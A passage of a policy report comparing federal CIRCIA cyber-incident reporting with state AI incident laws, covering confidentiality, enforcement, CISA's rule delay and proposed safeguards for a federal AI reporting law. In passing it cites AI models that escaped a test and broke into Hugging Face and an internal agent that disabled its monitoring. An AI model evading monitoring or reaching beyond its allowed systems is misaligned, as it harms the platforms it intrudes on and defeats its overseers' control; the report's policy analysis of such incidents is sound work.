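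The main advantage is timing, because state duties would stop applying only once a developer had filed a federal report, so a delay in opening the federal channel would leave no gap in reporting. A weak federal definition of a reportable incident would also do less damage. If a developer's safeguard against bioweapons requests stopped working and federal law did not make the failure reportable, California could still require a report.

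Developers would object, fairly, that they still had to check each incident against several definitions. The best answer is a broad federal definition. If federal law already covered stolen weights, escapes into closed systems and disabled monitoring, states would have less reason to add their own categories.

This compromise might have a better chance than the breach bills had, because it would not take away any protection residents already have. But it would give companies less than the uniform national rule they have sought, and their support for the breach bills depended on getting that rule.

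## Confidentiality, liability protection and enforcement

CIRCIA protects a company that reports an attack to CISA from having the report published, used as the basis for a fine or used in court. The company is still liable for the security failures behind the attack, which regulators and plaintiffs can prove from other evidence. CISA can't fine a company for failing to report, so it relies mainly on subpoenas. California and New York also keep AI incident reports from the public, and can fine large developers that don't report. But neither state limits how officials may use a report against the developer that sent it. A federal AI law should limit such use, though less than CIRCIA does, because the developer may have caused the harm.

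### What CIRCIA protects

The U.S. Code gives a reporting company five main protections:

- Public-records laws, federal or state, do not reach the report.
- Sending the report does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Normally, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider risks losing the right to withhold it from an opponent in court.
- CISA must conceal the victim's identity when it passes on lessons to infrastructure operators or the public.
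- Regulators may not use information they obtained "solely" through the report to regulate the company.
- Nobody can sue the company for filing the report or use the report as evidence.

Voluntary reports get the same protections, so a company that isn't sure whether its incident was "substantial" can report it without losing any of them.

### What CIRCIA leaves exposed

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Suppose the hospital chain in the earlier example tells CISA that the attackers got in through a server it had not updated for a year. HHS could not use that report to fine the chain, but it could act on the same facts in the chain's HIPAA report. It is less clear whether HHS could treat the CISA report as a tip and use its own powers to demand the server's maintenance records, because the ban covers using the information "to regulate", which might include deciding whom to investigate.

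A company can lose this protection when a regulator accepts reports made to CISA instead of requiring its own, as the Transportation Security Administration already does. CISA notes that the same happens when it accepts a report made under another agency's rule. That report isn't a CIRCIA report, even if it reaches CISA through a CIRCIA Agreement, so the other agency can use it against the company.

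The protection from lawsuits is also narrow, because it stops only suits based entirely on the filing. The chain's patients could still sue it for negligence, but they could not obtain the CISA report, a draft of it, or an email written only to check a fact for it. They could seek records of the technical investigation of the attack, even if the chain had copied parts of them into its report, because the investigation had another purpose.

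CISA's proposed rule might even help the patients, because a company that reports would have to keep relevant logs, its messages with the attackers and any forensic reports for at least two years after its last report to CISA. CISA wants these records for its analysts and for criminal investigators, but the requirement would also make the records more likely to still exist when a court orders the company to produce them.

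### How CISA can compel a report

The U.S. Code and the proposed rule set out an escalating series of steps:

1. CISA asks the company for information. It needs a reason to believe that the company failed to report, which can come from press coverage or anything else the government knows. CISA would also use these requests for incomplete reports. The company cannot appeal.
2. If CISA has no adequate answer after 72 hours, its director may issue a subpoena. The director cannot delegate this decision. The company would have seven days to appeal, but the appeal would go to the director.
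3. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director may refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce it. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

CISA's director would also refer a company's serious noncompliance to the DHS official who can suspend or bar companies from federal contracts, and could inform the officials who manage the company's existing contracts. These measures would threaten a defense supplier far more than a company that sells nothing to the government.

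The heaviest penalty is for knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a report or in an answer to CISA. It is a fine or up to five years in prison, or eight years if the false statement relates to terrorism. The penalty does not apply to an honest mistake that the company later corrects.

The protections give companies a reason to cooperate early. CISA must treat an answer to its first request like an ordinary report, but an answer to a subpoena loses the protections, and CISA can pass it to prosecutors or regulators to use against the company. However, a company can still hide an attack, wait to see whether CISA notices, and then answer the first request with the same protections as a company that reported on time. Contracting sanctions might deter some companies from doing this.

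State and local bodies are exempt from these steps, so CISA could subpoena a private hospital that failed to report but not a county hospital. One commenter asked CISA to exempt nonprofit fire departments as well. Others argued that companies hit by an incident are victims, and recommended collaboration over enforcement. Congress seems to have partly agreed, because the director must consider, before using any of these powers, how hard it was to tell whether an incident qualified.

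CISA must tell Congress every year how many requests, subpoenas and court referrals it has made, and publish at least the first two figures. An AI law could easily copy this requirement. The figures would show whether the agency was looking for unreported incidents, though not how many companies had hidden.

### A central store of reports as a target

If thousands of companies report their weaknesses to one agency, a single break-in could expose every company's weaknesses. Some participants at the June 2026 town halls raised this objection, and they had a recent example from CISA itself.

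In January 2024 an intruder got into a device guarding the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a CISA system that held chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans, as well as personal details of people the government had vetted for terrorist ties. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed software for running commands remotely and used it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data or got beyond the device. The files were encrypted, and the intruder did not have access to the keys. But CISA could not rule out exposure, so it notified everyone in the program.

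Encryption appears to have worked in this case, which suggests an agency can hold sensitive reports with reasonable safety. But even the national cybersecurity agency couldn't keep intruders off its own equipment. It was also holding records it no longer needed for day-to-day work, since Congress had let the chemical security program expire in July 2023, six months before the intrusion.

The statute already requires CISA to protect reports to a "moderate" security standard. CISA also plans to delete personal information unrelated to the threat, except contact details. Fein and colleagues note that it has invited suggestions for narrowing what a report must contain as well. Narrowing the reports would be the more useful step, because information that CISA never collects can't be stolen from it.

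A health-sector group asked for the legal protections to continue if someone steals or leaks a report. This would be worth stating in the rule, because a regulator that read a leaked report online might otherwise argue that it had not learned the facts "solely" from the company's filing.

An AI agency would hold far fewer reports, but some could be more dangerous than a typical ransomware report. An AI law could set a stronger security standard and also leave the most sensitive details with the developer. A provision modeled on CISA's record-keeping rule could require the developer to preserve its logs and full technical analysis, protect them from alteration, and produce them on a lawful request. Officials could then read the most sensitive details on the developer's premises and keep only a summary. This would make it harder to compare incidents across companies, but with so few developers,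 a small team could still do it.

### Protections and penalties in the AI laws

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's exemption, as published in Counsel Stack, also covers employee reports and developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. California officials can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

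Before California officials share a report, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. According to IRMI's summary, New York's office "may consider" the same risks "at its discretion". California therefore gives developers somewhat firmer assurance about where their reports will end up.

Neither state has copied CIRCIA's limits on how regulators and courts can use reports. If a developer tells Cal OES that it ignored a warning before losing control of a model, the attorney general could use that admission in a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it lets the Commission use a company's reports when supervising it.

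| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to reports | Exempt from the public-records law | Exempt from the public-records law | Confidentiality duties in the AI Act; exceptions to general access rules |
| Ban on using a report against the developer | None | None | None |
| Public summary of incidents | Yearly and anonymized, from January 2027 | Yearly and anonymized, from January 2028 | No yearly summary required |
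| Whistleblower route | Specific protections for staff who work on critical safety risks | Apparently only the state's general whistleblower law | EU whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act |

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the date of the first California summary. These summaries will be hard to anonymize. CISA can describe an attack on "a regional hospital" without revealing which of its 316,000 covered entities was attacked. If Cal OES described a model that escaped from a test and broke into a platform for sharing AI models, most readers who follow AI would know which company had developed it. Other developers might learn very little from a summary vague enough to protect that company.

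Whistleblowers matter more for AI than for cyberattacks. Ransomware locks up a company's computers, and the attackers often publish what they stole, so outsiders tend to find out. If a developer's internal AI agent disables its monitoring and does nothing else, perhaps only a few employees will ever know. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law protects staff responsible for critical safety risks who go to the attorney general or federal authorities, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. CIRCIA has nothing similar, and neither does the July FRONTIER Act.

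The state fines look small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. The maximum for a first violation in either state is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold for large developers. Such a company might accept the fine if a frank report could cost it far more in court. The EU's maximum, which rises with a company's turnover, is a stronger deterrent, and the EU can also impose it on a provider that gives misleading information in response to a formal request.

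### The case for protecting AI reports

The main argument for CIRCIA-style protection is that it would make reports more candid. The most useful report on an escaped model would explain which safeguard failed, whether anyone had noticed the problem earlier and what the developer still didn't understand. The developer's lawyers would want to remove all of that from a report that a prosecutor might read. Without those details, the developer could still comply with California law, which requires only a short, plain statement of what happened.

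Early warning also depends on candid reports. According to PYMNTS, Representative Moran presents his federal reporting bill as a way to alert policymakers when advanced systems behave dangerously or unexpectedly. But another developer would not know what to check from a bare notice that a model "bypassed a safeguard." Candid reports would also lead to better rules. Brookings describes California's strategy as using structured transparency to gather evidence for future regulation, and CIRCIA similarly allows agencies to use companies' reports when they write general rules.

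There is little direct evidence that legal protection makes companies more candid. CIRCIA's reporting duties have not started, so nobody can compare reports made with and without protection. The low reporting rate among Hive's victims is weak evidence for this, because those reports were mostly voluntary. A duty backed by fines gives companies a reason to file whether or not the law protects them. Protection would matter more for how much they disclose, and for borderline cases in which a company can decide that nothing reportable happened.

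### The case against it

The strongest objection to extending CIRCIA's protections to AI incident reports is that they could shield a company from the consequences of its own negligence. An AI developer may resemble the maker of a faulty product more than the victim of a crime, so the protections are harder to justify.

Defenders of CIRCIA can reply that it protects the report but still allows authorities to investigate the facts. California's count of incidents at OpenAI came from what the company told investigators, so a ban on using incident reports would not have affected that count.

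This reply is weaker when the developer holds all the evidence. Many cyberattacks leave evidence with customers, suppliers or the attackers, so a regulator has other ways to learn what happened. If a model misbehaves inside a developer's own network, the report may be the government's only source. A ban on using information obtained "solely" from the report could then give the developer near-immunity, especially under a bill like the July FRONTIER Act, which gives Commerce no general power to demand records. If CIRCIA's protections are extended to AI, the agency should also get investigative powers.

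The second objection is that confidentiality deprives the public of information it needs. People who use a model, or are exposed to its risks, have an interest in knowing if it escapes its developer's control. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI had not told the public about most of its incidents.

Secrecy is most useful while others could still exploit the reported weakness, which supports delaying publication rather than keeping reports secret forever. Medical device manufacturers already operate under more openness. The FDA publishes reports about device failures in a searchable database, and under its rules, filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. But the FDA warns that these reports can be incomplete or unverified, so public reporting does not guarantee detailed reporting.

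### Protection with conditions

Aviation offers a better model than CIRCIA for AI incident reporting because pilots, like AI developers, may be reporting their own mistakes. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use those reports to punish them. The program excludes accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports within ten days and meets some other conditions can also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation that the FAA discovers another way. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. That would not work as well for AI developers because there are only a handful of them, but the conditions for protection would also work for AI reporting.

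A federal AI law could protect a prompt and accurate report on these terms:

- The report stays out of private lawsuits, but the underlying logs and analysis do not.
- The agency can always act on it to stop a continuing danger, for example by seeking the suspension of a model.
- The agency can't base a fine for the incident on the report, unless someone has died or suffered serious injury, or the developer acted recklessly or broke the law deliberately.
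- A developer that reports late without a good reason, or lies, loses the protection, even if it answers the agency's first request in full.
- The agency publishes a plain account that names the developer once the weakness is fixed, or after six months at most, and leaves out details that would help someone repeat the incident.

Under these terms, if OpenAI had frankly reported the Hugging Face hack within three days of learning about it, the federal government could not have based a fine on the report unless OpenAI had been reckless. The government could have acted at once if the models were still running. Hugging Face could have used its own records to sue OpenAI, and California could have brought its case with the evidence from its investigation. The public would have had an official account by January 2027.

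Developers would object that the exception for recklessness still leaves them open to liability, since a regulator could call almost any serious failure reckless in hindsight. This concern would make some developers less candid in their reports. Congress could reduce the problem by defining recklessness narrowly, as knowingly ignoring a serious risk, and by requiring the agency to prove it with evidence other than the report.

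## Why the CISA rule is late

CISA's final rule was due on 4 October 2025, and the White House was still reviewing it more than a year later. CISA attributes the delay to comments asking for a narrower and clearer rule, and a lapse in DHS funding then added up to 11 weeks. No company has had to report under CIRCIA yet, because Congress made the reporting duties take effect only once the rule does. A federal AI law could avoid such a gap by putting its definitions and a start date in the statute, but a bad definition would then be harder to correct.

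### The timeline

Congress gave CISA 24 months from enactment to propose a rule and another 18 months from the proposal's publication to issue a final one, or three and a half years in all.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2022 | President Biden signs CIRCIA |
| 12 September 2022 | CISA publishes a request for information |
| 4 April 2024 | CISA publishes the proposed rule, 20 days late |
| 3 July 2024 | The extended comment period closes |
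| 15 August 2025 | A federal regulatory agenda gives May 2026 as the new target |
| 4 October 2025 | CISA misses the deadline for the final rule |
| 13 February 2026 | CISA announces seven town halls for March and April |
| 14 February to 30 April 2026 | DHS funding lapses and CISA postpones the town halls |
| 15 to 18 June 2026 | CISA holds the town halls, with more than 1,200 participants |
| 3 July 2026 | A new agenda gives September as the target |
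| 1 October 2026 | The final rule goes to the White House for review |

CISA consulted widely at the start. According to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026), the request for information drew about 130 comments, and about 730 people attended listening sessions. The proposed rule drew about 300 more comments. Little then happened in public until the town halls, which Crowell & Moring's *DHS Announces Virtual Town Halls on CIRCIA Final Rule* describes as the first regulatory action on CIRCIA in nearly two years.

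Fein and colleagues note that White House review can take up to 90 days, which for this rule would end on 30 December. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says that the White House has cleared many final rules in just a few weeks. This rule had been under review for almost six weeks when Mascellino reported on 10 November that it was still pending, and there has been no sign of publication since.

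The rule has no effective date yet. DHS classes it as a major rule, which normally can't take effect until at least 60 days after publication. If the review takes the full 90 days and CISA publishes the rule the same day, the earliest companies could have to start reporting is 28 February 2027, almost five years after CIRCIA became law. A lawsuit could delay it further, and companies generally can't challenge a rule in court until it is final.

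### The reasons on record

Before it missed the deadline, CISA announced that the final rule would be delayed until May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported that the new date appeared in the first regulatory agenda of President Trump's second term. A few weeks later, CISA said it wanted to "address Congressional intent and streamline CIRCIA's requirements" (Friedman, *CISA moves deadline to May 2026 for issuing final rule*, 2025). Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, told CyberScoop that many comments had stressed the need to reduce the rule's scope and burden, align it better with other federal requirements and make it clearer.

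This explanation combines two commonly cited causes, the breadth of the proposal and industry's opposition to it. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* also attributes the extra time to "significant public and industry pushback". According to SC Media, House Homeland Security Committee chairman Andrew Garbarino supported the delay, as did the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that wanted CISA to "realign the rule" with Congress's intent.

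CISA probably needed the extra time to decide how far to change the proposal. The number of comments can't have been the main problem, since CISA had 13 months to read about 300 of them before the new date appeared. In February 2026, four months after the final rule was due, CISA was still asking basic questions about who must report, including whether to keep the size test and which criteria could replace it for dams, food companies and commercial facilities. It also needed a new test for chemical plants, because the proposal had relied on the chemical security program that Congress let expire in 2023.

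The other documented cause is the funding lapse, which began the day after CISA announced the town halls. CISA says it did not hold them because of the lapse. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) warned at the time that funding lapses would probably delay the final rule.

The lapse delayed the rule by roughly 11 weeks, judging by the last town hall, which moved from 2 April to 18 June. CISA then took 15 weeks to send the rule to the White House. At the same pace after 2 April, it would have sent the rule in mid-July, so it would probably have missed the May target even without the lapse. The lapse also can't explain the missed October deadline, which came before it. A government-wide shutdown began three days before that deadline, but CISA had already moved its date by then.

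### Explanations that rest on inference

The change of administration probably contributed to the delay, though the evidence is circumstantial. The new date first appeared under President Trump, and CISA's talk of streamlining matches his administration's general policy. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) counts 24 deregulatory actions for fiscal year 2026 and no new regulatory actions of the kind the president's deregulation order restricts. But it also lists the CIRCIA rule as fully or partially exempt from that order, so the order probably didn't block it.

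Nobody can know whether the previous administration would have finished the rule on time, either. It had the comments for six months and left office more than eight months before the deadline.

Staff losses and leadership turnover at CISA are also plausible causes of the delay, since the rule is complicated. Geller reported in September 2026 that the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams. The two town hall notices, published just over three months apart, were issued under the names of different acting directors. But CISA's stated reasons for the delay include neither staffing nor turnover, and it is unclear how many of the vacancies were in the team writing the rule.

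Congress left the main definitions to CISA, so every argument about scope took place during the rulemaking. A company that disliked the proposal could hope for both a narrower rule and a later one. Leaving the definitions to CISA does not by itself explain the missed deadline, however, because Congress also allowed three and a half years to write them.

Late rules are also common at DHS. Its regulatory plan covers 14 rules, and the three with statutory deadlines have all missed them. The worst case is a rule on vetting railroad and public transportation workers. Congress wanted the checks done by August 2008, but DHS only proposed the rule in 2023 and plans to issue the final version in November 2026. The sample is small and biased, since rules finished on time drop out of the plan. Still, it suggests that a statutory deadline alone does little to prevent delay, whoever is president.

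On this evidence, the decision to rework a broad and unpopular proposal explains most of the delay. The funding lapse explains up to 11 weeks, and the effect of the staff losses is unknown.

### What operated in the meantime

Reporting incidents to CISA is still voluntary for most organizations outside the federal government. Mascellino notes that a separate program for critical infrastructure information can protect what they send from disclosure. CISA had assumed that reporting under CIRCIA would begin in 2026 and expected 72 reports a day, which would have come to about 24,000 by early December. Some victims will have reported voluntarily, but the Hive case suggests that many do not.

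CISA has meanwhile tried to get more detail from the voluntary reports. The form it released in November 2026 asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider. CISA hopes the added detail will help it connect incidents that look unrelated. Its announcement did not mention CIRCIA or whether companies would use the same form under the final rule, so companies can't yet use the form to tell what the rule will require.

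The older sector rules still apply. Banks must report attacks to their own regulators, and pipeline operators must report them to CISA under Transportation Security Administration directives. The reporting gap is widest in sectors such as water, where many utilities have no federal duty to report. The contractor rules that Starks described as nearing completion could also be finished before CIRCIA's. Some companies may then have to report to the government within 72 hours under their contracts before CIRCIA, which made 72 hours the standard, requires them to.

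The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects voluntary sharing, has also been unstable. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* reports that the Act expired on 1 October 2025 and that on 12 November Congress and the president extended it until 30 January 2026. During the six-week lapse, companies had neither CIRCIA's reporting system nor the older law's protections. Congress has since extended the Act again, and an October 2026 headline in the CyberEyeQ Newsletter gives its next expiry date as 11 December.

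Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported that associations of infrastructure operators had asked Congress to renew the information-sharing law for ten years. Their request is reasonable, since a company's lawyers can't easily approve a long-term sharing arrangement when its legal protection may end in a few weeks. But renewal would not fill the gap that CIRCIA left, because that law doesn't require anyone to report an incident.

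### Why the duty could not start without the rule

Under the U.S. Code, the reporting duties depend on CISA's final rule, which defines covered entities and covered cyber incidents and sets the dates when the duties take effect. So although the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines have been in the statute since 2022, they don't yet bind anyone.

Congress itself defined a ransom payment, set the deadline for reporting one, and applied the duty even to attacks too small to count as covered incidents. But because there is still no list of who must report, the hospital chain in the earlier example would not have to tell CISA if it paid a ransom today.

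The delay also postpones congressional oversight. CISA must brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports and the trends in them, but the first briefing isn't due until 60 days after the rule takes effect.

CIRCIA sets no automatic consequence for CISA missing its deadline. A court can order an agency to finish an overdue rule, but only if someone sues. The companies with the most at stake had asked for a narrower rule and so had little reason to hurry CISA. The people who might benefit from earlier warnings would struggle to show a court that the delay had harmed them.

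California's SB 53 doesn't depend on a rule in this way, because its text defines who must report and what they must report. Developers had to start reporting about three months after the governor signed it, though Cal OES still needed a way to receive the reports.

The comparison is a little unfair to Congress, because California was regulating a few companies that one technical threshold can identify. CIRCIA covers 16 sectors, and a statute that listed the right hospitals, water systems and telephone companies would have been long and probably wrong in places. A federal AI law would be more like California's, since it too would cover a few companies that one threshold can identify.

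### Four safeguards for an AI law

If Congress passed an AI reporting law in March 2027 and copied CIRCIA's timetable, the proposed rule would be due in March 2029 and the final rule in September 2030. If the agency were 14 months late, as CISA already is, developers would start reporting in November 2031 at the earliest. By then, the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were new in 2026, would be about five years old, a long time in AI development.

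Congress could reduce this risk in several ways:

| Safeguard | If the agency is late | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Duty set by statute, with its own start date | The duty starts anyway | A poor definition stays until Congress amends it |
| Interim rule, binding before the agency takes comments | There is no duty until the agency acts | The agency writes the rule in a hurry |
| Fixed default, which applies if there is no rule by a set date | The default applies | A lenient default rewards delay |
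| State duties that end only when the federal duty operates | The states still receive reports | Developers face several duties for longer |

A duty set by statute is the most reliable approach. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines the terms in the bill and gives Commerce 180 days to open a reporting channel. Commerce could still be late, but opening a secure channel for a few companies is much easier than settling the scope of a rule for 316,000. The law could also name a fallback, such as an existing CISA portal, so that developers can report from the first day.

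An interim rule would let the agency's experts write the definitions and correct them after seeing real reports. Federal agencies sometimes issue such rules, and DHS's plan includes an interim final rule to withdraw flood-protection standards. But agencies normally have to publish a proposal first unless they have a good reason to skip it or Congress lets them, and CIRCIA explicitly required one. An AI law could authorize an interim rule within, for example, 90 days. This would remove the longest stages of rulemaking, but it would not help if the agency was short of staff or did not want to regulate.

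Companies have a reason to want a rule on time if the law sets a fixed default that takes effect when the agency misses its deadline. Congress used one in 1984, when it amended the hazardous waste law to bar companies from putting certain wastes in landfills if the Environmental Protection Agency did not set treatment standards for them by certain dates. Waste producers then had more to fear from a late rule than from a strict one. The agency issued the last major set of standards in May 1990, just as the final deadline arrived.

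CIRCIA already lists the minimum that a covered incident must involve, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality or a disruption of business operations. Congress could have used that list as a default, applying it from October 2025 to a few easily identified groups, such as nuclear plants and large hospitals, until CISA finished the rule. But if the default were weaker than the likely rule, companies would prefer that CISA never finish.

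Keeping state reporting duties in force would limit the harm from federal delay, though it would not make the federal government act faster. In the 2027 example, a law that ended state duties on enactment would leave more than four years with no duty to report AI incidents to any American government. If state duties ended only when the federal office began accepting reports, California, New York and Illinois would continue to receive them. Developers would still have to comply with state law during a federal delay, which might make them less inclined to ask for one. This safeguard covers only incidents that state law covers, so it would not have produced a report on a theft of model weights that injured nobody.

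### Speed and the risk of a bad definition

The best argument for CIRCIA's slower method is that legislators may write a poor definition, as in SB 53. Ten months after the governor signed that law, the Hugging Face hack fell outside its reporting threshold, at least in the state's view. Cal OES can't fix this by regulation, so the legislature has to amend the law.

A rule on CIRCIA's timetable would have done no better, because if Congress had ordered one in September 2025, the proposal would have been due in September 2027, 14 months after the hack. California at least learned of the flaw in its definition from a real incident, and within four months it recommended wider reporting. CISA has spent more than four years on its definitions and has not yet tested them on a mandatory report.

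Covering too many organizations would have made CIRCIA far more expensive, so CISA had good reason to be careful about scope. In an AI reporting law, a definition that is too broad would produce some unnecessary reports from a handful of companies, but one that is too narrow could leave the government unaware of a stolen model, so legislators who are unsure should err on the broad side.

A sensible AI law would itself set the compute threshold, a short list of reportable events and a start date. It would let the agency revise the list, with a faster procedure for adding events than for removing them. For example, the agency could add an event through an interim rule that expires after 18 months unless the agency completes the ordinary rulemaking process. If models began to fail in an unforeseen way, the agency could start requiring developers to report those failures within weeks. To remove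 an event, the agency would first have to publish a proposal and take public comments, so that a company could not get rid of a duty through quiet lobbying.

Developers could fairly object that this gives the agency too much power to expand their duties. Congress could limit additions to events that involve a model's security, its developer's control over it, or a risk of catastrophic harm. The expiry date would also help, because each addition would lapse unless the agency defended it in public.

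None of these safeguards would provide staff to read the reports. CISA's experience with funding lapses and vacancies suggests that Congress should fund the AI office in the same law that creates the reporting duty, ideally for several years at a time. Otherwise the duty could start on schedule, but the office could be closed when the first report of an escaped model arrived.
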